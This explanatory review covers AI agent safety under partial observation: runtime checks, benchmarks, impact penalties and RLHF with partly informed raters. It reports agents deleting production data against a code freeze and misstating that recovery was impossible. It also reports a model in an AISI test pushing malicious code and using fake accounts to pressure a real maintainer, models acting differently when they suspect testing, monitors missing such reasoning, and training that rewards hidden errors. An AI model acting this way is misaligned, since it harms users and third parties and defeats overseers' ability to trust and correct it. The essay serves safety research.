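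For example, if an anomaly affects a tenth of a period and a monitor examines four randomly timed texts, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them is affected. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, no detector can catch the anomaly more than 39% of the time. For the court order, the second term is zero, so the monitor would raise an alarm no more often than it does for harmless volumes.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a similar limit for any check that permits or blocks actions. Take an action that is safe in one state and dangerous in another. Then

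chance of permitting it when safe ≤ chance of permitting it when dangerous + δ

where δ measures how well the observations distinguish the two states, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if a checker can always tell them apart. If δ is 0, a check that permits only 1% of the dangerous actions can permit at most 1% of the safe ones. More computing power or a cleverer rule does not help. The rice trials fit this pattern. The colour-only robot poured from 18% of empty bottles and 14% of full ones, which is possible even if the observations barely differ. The robot with touch poured from 60% and 14%, which requires a δ of at least 0.46 if those rates are exact.

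The theorem leaves several ways to operate safely. A designer can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by keeping full bottles away from the robot. The agent can also choose an action that is safe in both states, such as holding the bottle upright. If neither is possible, the agent can switch to a fallback, an emergency procedure that the designers have separately shown to be safe.

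### A fallback that caused harm

A fallback, such as pulling over, can itself be dangerous if the system misjudges the situation. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending the company's permits, the taxi then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

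In a recall notice that November, Cruise said its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. Pulling over after a side collision can be sensible because it gets the car out of traffic, but it was the wrong thing to do with a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after more kinds of collision.

Novelty detection would not necessarily have prevented this, because the taxi had already detected a collision but misclassified it. A better fallback would have been acceptable under every explanation the car could not rule out. Staying still also had risks, such as being hit by another vehicle, but they were much smaller than the risk of moving with someone underneath.

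### How far the evidence reaches

Better predictions do not necessarily make a world model safer. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lambert and colleagues in which an optimiser altered a model used to balance a pole on a cart. The altered model predicted test data as well as before, but its control of the pole became much worse. A small error that changes which action looks safest can matter more than a large error in the background of an image.

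Planning can magnify such errors, because a planner searches for actions that the model rates highly. Wan and colleagues consider a case where every proposed action is dangerous and a check has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If the errors are independent and the agent keeps proposing new actions until one passes, the chance of accepting a dangerous action is 40% within 10 proposals and 92% within 50. If all the errors have the same cause, the chance stays at 5% however many actions the agent proposes.

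The survey found methods that help a latent state retain safety-relevant information, but no general way to certify that it has retained enough. In the survey, Domberg and Schildbach's experiments count as direct evidence that a world model can support detection, but not that a system would recover afterwards. According to the survey, a monitor and a planner may also rely on the same camera or latent state, so a single error can cause both to fail.

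Evidence about the whole chain from prediction to harm is scarce. Many of the studies Wang and colleagues reviewed show a failure in a model's predictions or a planner's choices, but fewer trace its effects on actions and later updates. None of the evaluation resources they examined combines tests of whether the internal state is valid, whether the model ranks alternative actions correctly, whether physical harm results, and whether an intervention comes in time.

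## Do today's AI agents check what they cannot see before they act?

The robot that watched hot wax through a colour camera could not measure the wax's temperature. An agent that runs commands can usually check what it cannot see by listing files, querying a database or asking its user before it acts. Current models mostly make such checks when someone tells them where to look. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, agents deleted live data without making a check that was available. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed an attack that a model had attempted during a test, the model continued even after researchers supplied the facts that should have stopped it.

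### What reaches the agent

A language-model agent observes its environment as text. A command that lists a directory returns file names and sizes, but not who opens those files every Monday, whether a copy exists elsewhere, or whether a second agent is halfway through rewriting one of them. The agent could find some of these facts by running one more command, but others are not recorded in any log.

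The agent's memory is also text of limited length. On long tasks, a program replaces the older part of the log with a summary, in a step called compaction. The agent then loses any information the summary leaves out, unless it looks it up again.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses reports of agents that damaged people's files. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the agent's project to system files, the user's other files, or secrets such as access keys. Confining agents to the project folder would prevent much of this, but it would also break ordinary work, since many programs read settings stored elsewhere. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong. Of the losses for which the reports show whether the data could be recovered, 40% were wholly or partly permanent. People seldom report uneventful runs, so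 these figures don't measure how often agents damage files.

An agent could check only before irreversible actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those that a later action can make up for, and those that are irreversible. It treats a task's reversibility as determined by the agent's tools before work begins. That is too optimistic for the storage agent, because a later action can make up for deleting a volume only if a backup survives. The agent can't classify the deletion without knowing this hidden state.

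### Do agents look, ask or guess?

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) measured what agents read before an irreversible step. In each of its 60 short stories, the agent may read two or three records, then travels back in time once to change something, and can read nothing afterwards. In one story, a dance troupe needs its dragon head on the van and has to gather at the right gate. A notice names the gate, so an agent that doesn't read it has to guess which gate is right.

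Reading can also lower the agent's chance of success, because Zhang adds the rule that whatever the agent has read stays true after it travels back. The troupe forgets the dragon head seven times in ten, and a photo shows whether it did. An agent that doesn't look at the photo can load the head itself, but one that looks and sees the head on its stand can no longer move it. Looking first therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

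The first column of figures below covers 15 stories in which the agent needs one particular record. The other two columns cover 30 stories in which reading one record is harmful.

| Model | Read the needed record | Read the harmful record | Succeeded despite the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 100% | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 89% | 56% | 67% |
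| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 72% | 45% |
| Best possible policy | 100% | 0% | 91% |

The four newer models did better on every measure than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from July 2024. They rarely skipped a record they needed. They were much less reliable at recognizing when a check would do harm, and the larger Claude Sonnet read the harmful record twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku. Haiku and Luna could apply the rule, since they almost never attempted the change they needed once a record had blocked it, but they did not apply it before reading.

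A one-sentence reminder that reading can make some changes impossible reduced harmful reads by Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. Placing it in the rules removed a third to a half of those reads, and placing it under every record brought them down to between 1% and 6%. Nothing helped GPT-4o-mini. Zhang suggests that developers of real agents might do better to attach such warnings to each tool than to state them once at the start, but did not test this. Zhang also cites another benchmark in which similar hints had no measurable effect.

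The time-travel setting is artificial, but real checks can also have consequences. Detaching a storage volume for an hour to see whether anything breaks can take the live system down. In one respect, the test is easier than work on a live system. Zhang's prompt lists every record, with a description of what each one covers and a statement that all of them are accurate, while an agent on a live system has to think of the check itself. The rates of 89% to 100% are therefore probably higher than the same models would reach on a live system.

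Agents often ignore useful information they come across in their environment, according to work by Engländer and colleagues (2026) that Zhang cites. Zhang also cites *Contract-Bench* (2026), in which agents acted on observations that had expired. Lee and colleagues (2026) found the opposite fault: models made checks that could not change their decision.

Agents can also fill a gap by asking a person. *ClarEval* (2026) argues that common coding benchmarks train agents not to ask, because an agent maximises its pass rate by guessing what the user meant. Newer benchmarks allow questions. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), six coding models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, get a vague description of a program and may ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) sets no limit and lets the agent decide when to stop. The questions in these benchmarks are about what the user wants, and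 a wrong guess produces the wrong program, which someone can rewrite. The benchmarks are therefore only indirect evidence about whether an agent would ask before deleting something.

Developers can also build the check into the action. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared ways for an agent to edit a file. If the agent gives a line number and someone has since added one line above it, the edit corrupts the file 99.1% of the time, without any error message. If the agent instead quotes the text it expects to find, the computer checks for that text first, and the edit fails without changing the file when the text is no longer there.

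Althoubi also built an automatic check that caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10% of valid ones. It tests whether a command is well formed, whether the program exists and whether the options are real, so a correctly written command to delete the wrong volume would pass.

### Four deletions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a platform whose AI agent builds programs on request. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted his production database. According to the newsletter AI Eng Simplified, the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and the agent explained that it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

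If that explanation is right, the agent could have checked its connection, since an empty result can mean either that there are no records or that the query went wrong. But the agent did not need to know which it was, because Lemkin had already told it not to touch anything.

The agent then made a second mistake, this time because it lacked a fact. It told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to a blog post by Vanlightly. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. That description applied to the development environment, so the agent could not have been certain that a rollback would restore the production data, but it had no basis for calling recovery impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad,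 announced several safeguards, including automatic separation of development databases from production ones.

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 was closer to a simple failure to check. Gizmochina reports that the agent, while working in a test environment, searched the code, found an access token in a separate file and used it to delete a storage volume. It could have asked the company's founder, or checked which systems used the volume, what else the token allowed and whether the backups would survive. According to Computing, the call that deleted the volume also erased the backups stored with it, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

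The agent could not check other facts before acting. It had no harmless way to test whether the hosting company's interface would require confirmation before a deletion, and it could not have known how much the company's staff would manage to restore.

A month earlier, according to AI Eng Simplified, an agent running Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's production database while removing duplicates it had created by mistake. AI Productivity's *Claude Code Nuked a Developer's Production Database and 2.5 Years of Records* describes what appears to be the same case, in which the snapshots that would normally allow recovery were also lost. Since the agent had made the duplicates, the log of its own earlier commands was an obvious place to check which items were copies. Probably only the owner could have told it whether anyone kept another copy outside the system.

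A fourth case shows how an agent can lose information it once had. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted emails belonging to the safety director of Meta Superintelligence, who had told it to wait for her approval. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she explained that the agent had lost the instruction when it summarised its conversation history. Such a summary need not show that anything is missing, so the agent could not have noticed the gap by rereading it, but it could still have asked before deleting the emails.

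The paper proposes recording consent outside the conversation, so that summarizing the conversation cannot remove it. Reviewers could then identify every unapproved deletion, provided the agent used a dedicated tool for deleting emails. If it used a general command line, the record would show that the agent ran an unapproved command but not which emails it deleted.

### When the agent has the facts and acts anyway

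AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a test of AI models' cyber abilities. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

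In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This looks like another false assumption about a hidden state. If the assumption caused the attack, correcting it should prevent the attack, and AISI's researchers tested this.

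In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the record of the run up to just before the model submitted its code and had it compacted into a summary. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue its task from this summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses. Separately, from the same starting point, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

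After about four facts were added, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behavior did not change, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 facts in the summary. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack had far more effect, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

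The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. The researchers see this one-sided pattern as support for "motivated reasoning", in which the model arrives at whatever belief lets it continue. They also suggest that Anthropic's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not test this.

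Running all the replays in a simulation weakens the experiment, because a model that doubted the added facts was right to do so and might have attacked less often if it had believed them. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. However, the original attack was on a real person, and the model justified it in the same way.

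Mythos 5 was the most pronounced case, but six of the seven models compared, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

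The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. That is an improvement on earlier Claude models, but the researchers think it may be partly because the model more often suspected it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this awareness or better training explains the progress. By contrast, AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

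Better information would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, if the agent's account of its guess is accurate. It would also have helped, at least at first, in four earlier incidents that Anthropic reviewed separately. In those incidents, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. But an extra sensor, a better inspection command or a monitor that supplies missing facts only helps an agent that acts on what it learns. Mythos 5 could state the relevant facts correctly and attacked anyway, and the Replit agent made changes after being told not to change anything.

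People have to deny agents like these the means of doing harm. Keeping live data in a separate database protects it whatever the agent believes, and Järviniemi and colleagues call it essential to build test environments in which a model cannot cause harm even if it tries.

Monitoring is less dependable here because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may accept the agent's false premise. Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in the company's own incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

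## Can an agent avoid side effects it cannot observe?

Designers who cannot list every harm could instead penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. With such a penalty, called an impact measure, nobody has to think of court orders, billing jobs or backups in advance. It would also remove the incentive that the theorems on unmentioned attributes rely on, since the agent would no longer gain by using up whatever its objective leaves out. But the agent calculates the penalty from its own model of the world, so the penalty covers only the changes that the model predicts.

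### From billions of variables to a few goals

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets the weight of R. The comparison is with a world in which the AI was never switched on. One version describes the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. R is then the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. The AI does not have to measure them all, but it has to estimate whether it would change them.

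*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) introduced a measure based on which states the agent can still reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the penalty for one state, in a world without chance, as

max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ)

Here n is the number of steps the agent now needs to reach that state, n′ is the number it would have needed by default, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent could have restored a database in two steps. The penalty is 0.081 for an action that makes this take three steps and 0.81 for one that makes it impossible. Relative reachability averages such penalties over all states, so it can penalize a large irreversible change more than a small one. A plain penalty for irreversibility is the same for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

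Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of the values for doing nothing, multiplies by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from the task reward. The penalty counts gains in value as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

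Suppose the volume named "staging" holds the company's only complete backups. The agent has two auxiliary goals, with these values:

| Auxiliary goal | If it does nothing | If it deletes the volume | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore customer records after a crash | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Store a large new data set | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The penalty of 1.0 divided by 1.5 is 0.67. If freeing the disk space earns 0.5 and λ is 1, deleting the volume scores 0.5 − 0.67 = −0.17. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent leaves the volume alone, even though nobody told it that deleting backups was harmful.

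### Where the calculation needs the state

Now suppose the agent's model does not represent the backups. The agent may assume the records can be restored from somewhere else, and so put the first goal at 0.9 whether or not it deletes the volume. Destroying the backups then adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty comes only from the 0.2 for the extra free space, which is harmless, and the deletion scores 0.37. Raising λ above 3.75 would stop the agent, but it would also stop it from deleting an empty volume.

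Relative reachability fails in the same way. If the model has no state that depends on the backups, the agent finds every state as easy to reach after the deletion as before. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure needs at least one variable that the agent expects the loss to affect. Osogami objects that impact measures need observable states.

The baseline, meaning what would have happened anyway, also depends on hidden facts. If another program is about to delete the backups, the agent changes little by deleting them first. An agent that wrongly believes another program is about to delete them will underestimate its own impact.

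Choosing a baseline is difficult even when the agent sees everything. If it compares the present with the starting state, it has a reason to stop people from changing things. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may undo its own work. In one published example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have if the robot had done nothing.

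Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. However, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door to go shopping, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door. By the next step, doing nothing would already lead to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to prevent it. Counting delayed effects requires simulating the future, which makes the penalty depend even more on the model.

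### Averaging over hidden states

Some researchers have extended impact measures to POMDPs, but they differ in what they hide from the agent. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) hides only the true reward, which a human reveals later, and lets the agent see the state of the world throughout. It proves that the agent should balance the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue a range of goals later. This justifies keeping options open when the agent does not know what people want, but the proof does not cover agents that cannot see part of the world's state.

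Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, hides the state as well and averages each auxiliary goal over the agent's belief:

BeliefAUP = (1 ÷ k) × Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here k is the number of auxiliary goals, and E_b[uᵢ] and E_b′[uᵢ] are the expected values of goal i under the agent's beliefs before and after the action. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is "production data intact", and the agent assigns a 3.1% probability to production sharing the volume. Deleting the volume lowers the expected value from 1 to 0.969, so the penalty is 0.031. Nayebi's design gives low impact much more weight than the task, so even a small penalty can block an action.

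Averaging over the possible states before taking the difference can hide a change completely. Suppose a command toggles automatic backups, and the agent thinks they are equally likely to be on or off. It expects a 50% chance of working backups both before and after the command, so the penalty is zero, even though the command is certain to change the setting and has a 50% chance of turning backups off. Taking the difference in each possible state before averaging would give a penalty of 1.

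Neither version helps with a state that is missing from the agent's belief. Nayebi also notes that estimates of impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text), but agents that use tools for hours would need richer data. Nayebi adds that work on extending the penalty to open-ended sets of actions is unfinished.

### An imperfect model that keeps changing

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) propose dropping the assumption that the agent knows how the world works. Their agent has only an imperfect model that predicts the next observation from past observations and an action. It must use this model to work out both the baseline and its own impact, and the impact measure compares two histories of observations instead of two states. If the agent expects the same observations with and without the backups, destroying them has no measured impact.

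Learning more about the world should reduce such errors, but it can also make the impact measure stop working. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who loses their religious faith and no longer considers private blasphemy serious. Suppose developers teach the storage agent that losing a "snapshot" is a large impact. If the agent later learns a more detailed model that describes only blocks of data, it may no longer connect that lesson to anything in the model. Naiff and Goel ask how existing measures behave when an agent's model changes like this, and whether an agent could learn from human judgments what counts as a large impact.

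Naiff and Goel also worry that an agent penalized for its predicted impact could reduce the penalty by tampering with the model that makes the prediction. For example, it could adopt a model in which the backups are safe elsewhere. They think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a lower penalty also frees the agent to pursue its goals in the real world. Mythos 5's one-sided arguments that its target was simulated look similar, though Mythos 5 had no impact penalty to reduce.

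Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered that an AI might alter its own probability estimates. One answer is that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too. They did not find this fully reassuring, because if the penalty refers to "the output of that box over there", for example, the AI could physically modify the box.

Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact, without altering the world model. Changes to the world model would then be less likely to disrupt how the agent judges impact. But they add that the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and the human raters would still have to know that the backups existed.

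### Problems that better observation would not solve

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe several problems that remain even when the agent knows the state:

- **Unsafe inaction:** Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent that is driving a car on a highway.
- **Chaotic environments:** Small actions can have large but unimportant effects, such as changes in the weather. The better an agent predicts these effects, the more the penalty pushes it to do nothing.
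- **Harmless and beneficial changes:** A chemical plant that pays for the total mass of its waste may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more harmless waste.
- **The weight of the penalty:** A high weight stops the agent from working, and a low one allows harm. Designers who lower it step by step may jump straight from one to the other.

They suggest treating a high penalty as a reason to ask a human for feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward. This would suit the storage agent when it suspects that a volume holds backups. If the agent has no idea that the backups exist, the penalty would be low and the agent would not ask about them.

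### From small grids to language models

In early experiments, Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small simulated gridworlds, with tasks such as reaching a goal without pushing a crate into a corner. AUP gave the best outcome in all five, compared with three for relative reachability and two for ordinary reinforcement learning. This AUP agent planned with a perfect model of its world, but a version without a model failed the test in which the agent was supposed to leave its off-switch alone.

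Larger worlds required approximations. The exact method of Krakovna and colleagues ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes. Their approximate version caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent without a penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to large worlds based on the Game of Life, where it avoided many side effects with a single random auxiliary goal.

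A recent method applies the idea to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The weight λ changes after every step:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

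where α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each step without an observed loss lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean steps therefore cancel one violation.

The tests used text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game.

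| Setting | Rate of violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The method came close to its targets, and meeting the loosest one did not reduce reward. It also kept violations near their targets in a test on coding tasks. But its guarantee depends on someone observing the losses. The proof allows for random errors that average out and for limited delays, but not for a class of harm that nobody ever detects. If the storage agent destroys backups and nobody notices, the step counts as clean and λ falls.

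The proof also requires every action other than the baseline to have a penalty above zero. If all the overseers give a deletion the same scores as doing nothing, no value of λ will block it. In the games, the baseline was the action with the fewest violations from a list of categories, so the designers still had to define what counted as harm. Overman and Bayati note that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

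Other recent work narrows what counts as a side effect. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts changes only to external components named in a contract, such as databases and production systems. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents can do each other favours that harm an absent team. Among the favours designed as traps, penalising this harm reduced its rate from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on language-model agents tests for risky actions or blocks them from outside. These approaches are easier to apply than a general penalty on change, but someone must identify what to protect.

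### When broad goals register an unnamed harm

Defenders of AUP reply that unrelated goals often depend on the same things. Breaking a factory machine, for example, interferes with every product the machine could make. In one gridworld, Turner and colleagues needed only five random auxiliary goals to prevent the side effect. They speculate that a few goals related to the task would also make an agent cautious in partially observable environments. They suggest first training an agent on several ordinary jobs, then using what it learned about them as its auxiliary goals.

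This could work for the storage agent. If it had practised restoring databases, it might have learned that restores fail when certain volumes are missing. Deleting such a volume would then lower the value of its "restore" goal, even if nobody had listed backups as something to protect. This only works if one of the auxiliary goals depends on the backups and the agent has learned about that dependence from experience.

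The agent's current observations must also show that this volume is one that matters. If only one in twenty similar-looking volumes holds backups, the agent's estimate for the "restore" goal averages over all of them, and the drop of 0.8 in the first example shrinks to 0.04.

Discounting also reduces the weight given to harm in the distant future. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 1.8% of its value, so losing the backups would barely reduce the discounted reward for a goal that needs them only then.

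Adding more goals does not always help. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) points out that when an agent sees only observations, different hidden processes can look the same on every goal up to a given length. The defenders' reply is therefore most convincing for sweeping changes. Taking over the company's whole network would affect nearly every goal the agent's designers might choose, but deleting one forgotten volume might affect none of them until somebody needed the backups.

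## What happens when the human judge sees less than the agent?

If the storage agent deletes backups that nobody needs yet, the person who reviews its work sees a tidy report and more free disk space. Training the agent on such reviews rewards the deletion. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that training on partly informed ratings can favour agents that hide their failures or sacrifice real results to make a good impression. Other theorems show that even an assistant with the same goals as its user may do best by hiding information or acting without permission.

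### Training on ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to train language models. People compare two samples of a model's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, which predicts these choices, and then train the language model to score well on it.

In the mathematical version, every run of the agent has a return G, which is the total reward the human would give it with full knowledge. The human sometimes chooses the worse of two runs, but less often when the difference is large:

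Pr(choose run 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

A higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and the first run is better by 2 points, the human chooses it 88% of the time. Each probability gives the difference in return between two runs, so enough comparisons determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

This reasoning assumes that the human sees everything. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes approved because the hand seemed to have grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball.

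Lang and colleagues therefore replace G in the formula with an apparent return, which is the average of G over everything the rater thinks may have happened, given the observations. They prove that RLHF then selects the policy with the highest average apparent return, assuming unlimited comparisons and a fixed observation for each state. The apparent and true averages would agree if the rater knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, but such a rater could work out the policy's value without watching the agent.

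### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater overestimates a run when its apparent return is higher than its true return, and underestimates it when the apparent return is lower. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over a policy's runs and compare the policy with the truly best one. They define two failures:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a larger average overestimation and a higher average apparent return than the best policy.
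- Overjustification: the policy has a smaller average underestimation and a lower average true return than the best policy.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. By the paper's central theorem, if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and would not select the best one, then the selected policy shows at least one of the two failures. This follows because a policy's average apparent return equals its average true return plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. A policy that is truly worse than the best one but looks better must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation.

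In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The agent gets 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 more for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes this, and the agent loses 1 more point for a hidden failure. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped it, or failed to install it and hidden the error.

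The table gives the returns in two settings. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and a rater who sees no mention of it thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the rater thinks that chance is 90%.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return, first setting | Apparent return, first setting | True return, second setting | Apparent return, second setting |
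|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, normal logging is the best policy, but the rater would prefer one that hides errors. A visible failure has an apparent return of −4, while a hidden one has an apparent return of −2 because the rater thinks the agent may never have tried. To prevent this effect, called deceptive inflation, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure.

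In the second setting, the agent no longer hides errors, but the rater is suspicious enough to mistake a skipped installation for a hidden failure. The agent should skip CUDA because installing it will probably fail. RLHF instead selects an agent that attempts the installation and usually fails where the rater can see it. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points.

In a similar example, the log records only errors, so a log with no errors could mean that the agent succeeded or that it never tried. An optimistic rater rewards the agent for skipping the job, and a sceptical one rewards it for filling the log with details that nobody wants. If the job succeeds half the time and the clutter lowers the score by 1 point, the rater rewards skipping the job once they think there is more than a 30% chance that a log with no errors means success.

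Lang and colleagues trained agents in small simulations of these examples, and the agents changed their behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted. The raters were also simulated, so the experiment tests the mathematics but not how people rate agents.

### What a trainer can recover from the ratings

Suppose the trainer knows exactly what the rater believes after every possible observation. The ratings still reveal only averages over those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that they determine the return function up to a constant and a remainder called the ambiguity:

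ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

Here Γ converts rewards for single states into returns for whole runs, and B converts those returns into the returns a rater expects after each observation. The ambiguity therefore contains every change in the returns that rewards for single states could produce and that averages to zero under each of the rater's beliefs.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, adding 100 points to the return for success with suppressed errors and subtracting 100 from the return for success with normal logging would not change any rating. A trainer who inferred these altered returns would produce an agent that hides errors. The second example has no ambiguity, because ratings of other logs determine the missing values.

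Correcting for the rater's beliefs produced the best policy in three of four test cases in which ordinary RLHF had failed. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the trainer's model of the rater cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

Lang and Forré describe a run by features such as "disk space freed" or "backups lost", because nobody could write down a rater's probability for every possible history of a company's computers. The return is a weighted sum of the features actually present, and the rating is the same weighted sum over the features the rater believes are present. The ratings determine every return if scaling the rater's beliefs and adding them together can reproduce every combination of features that can occur.

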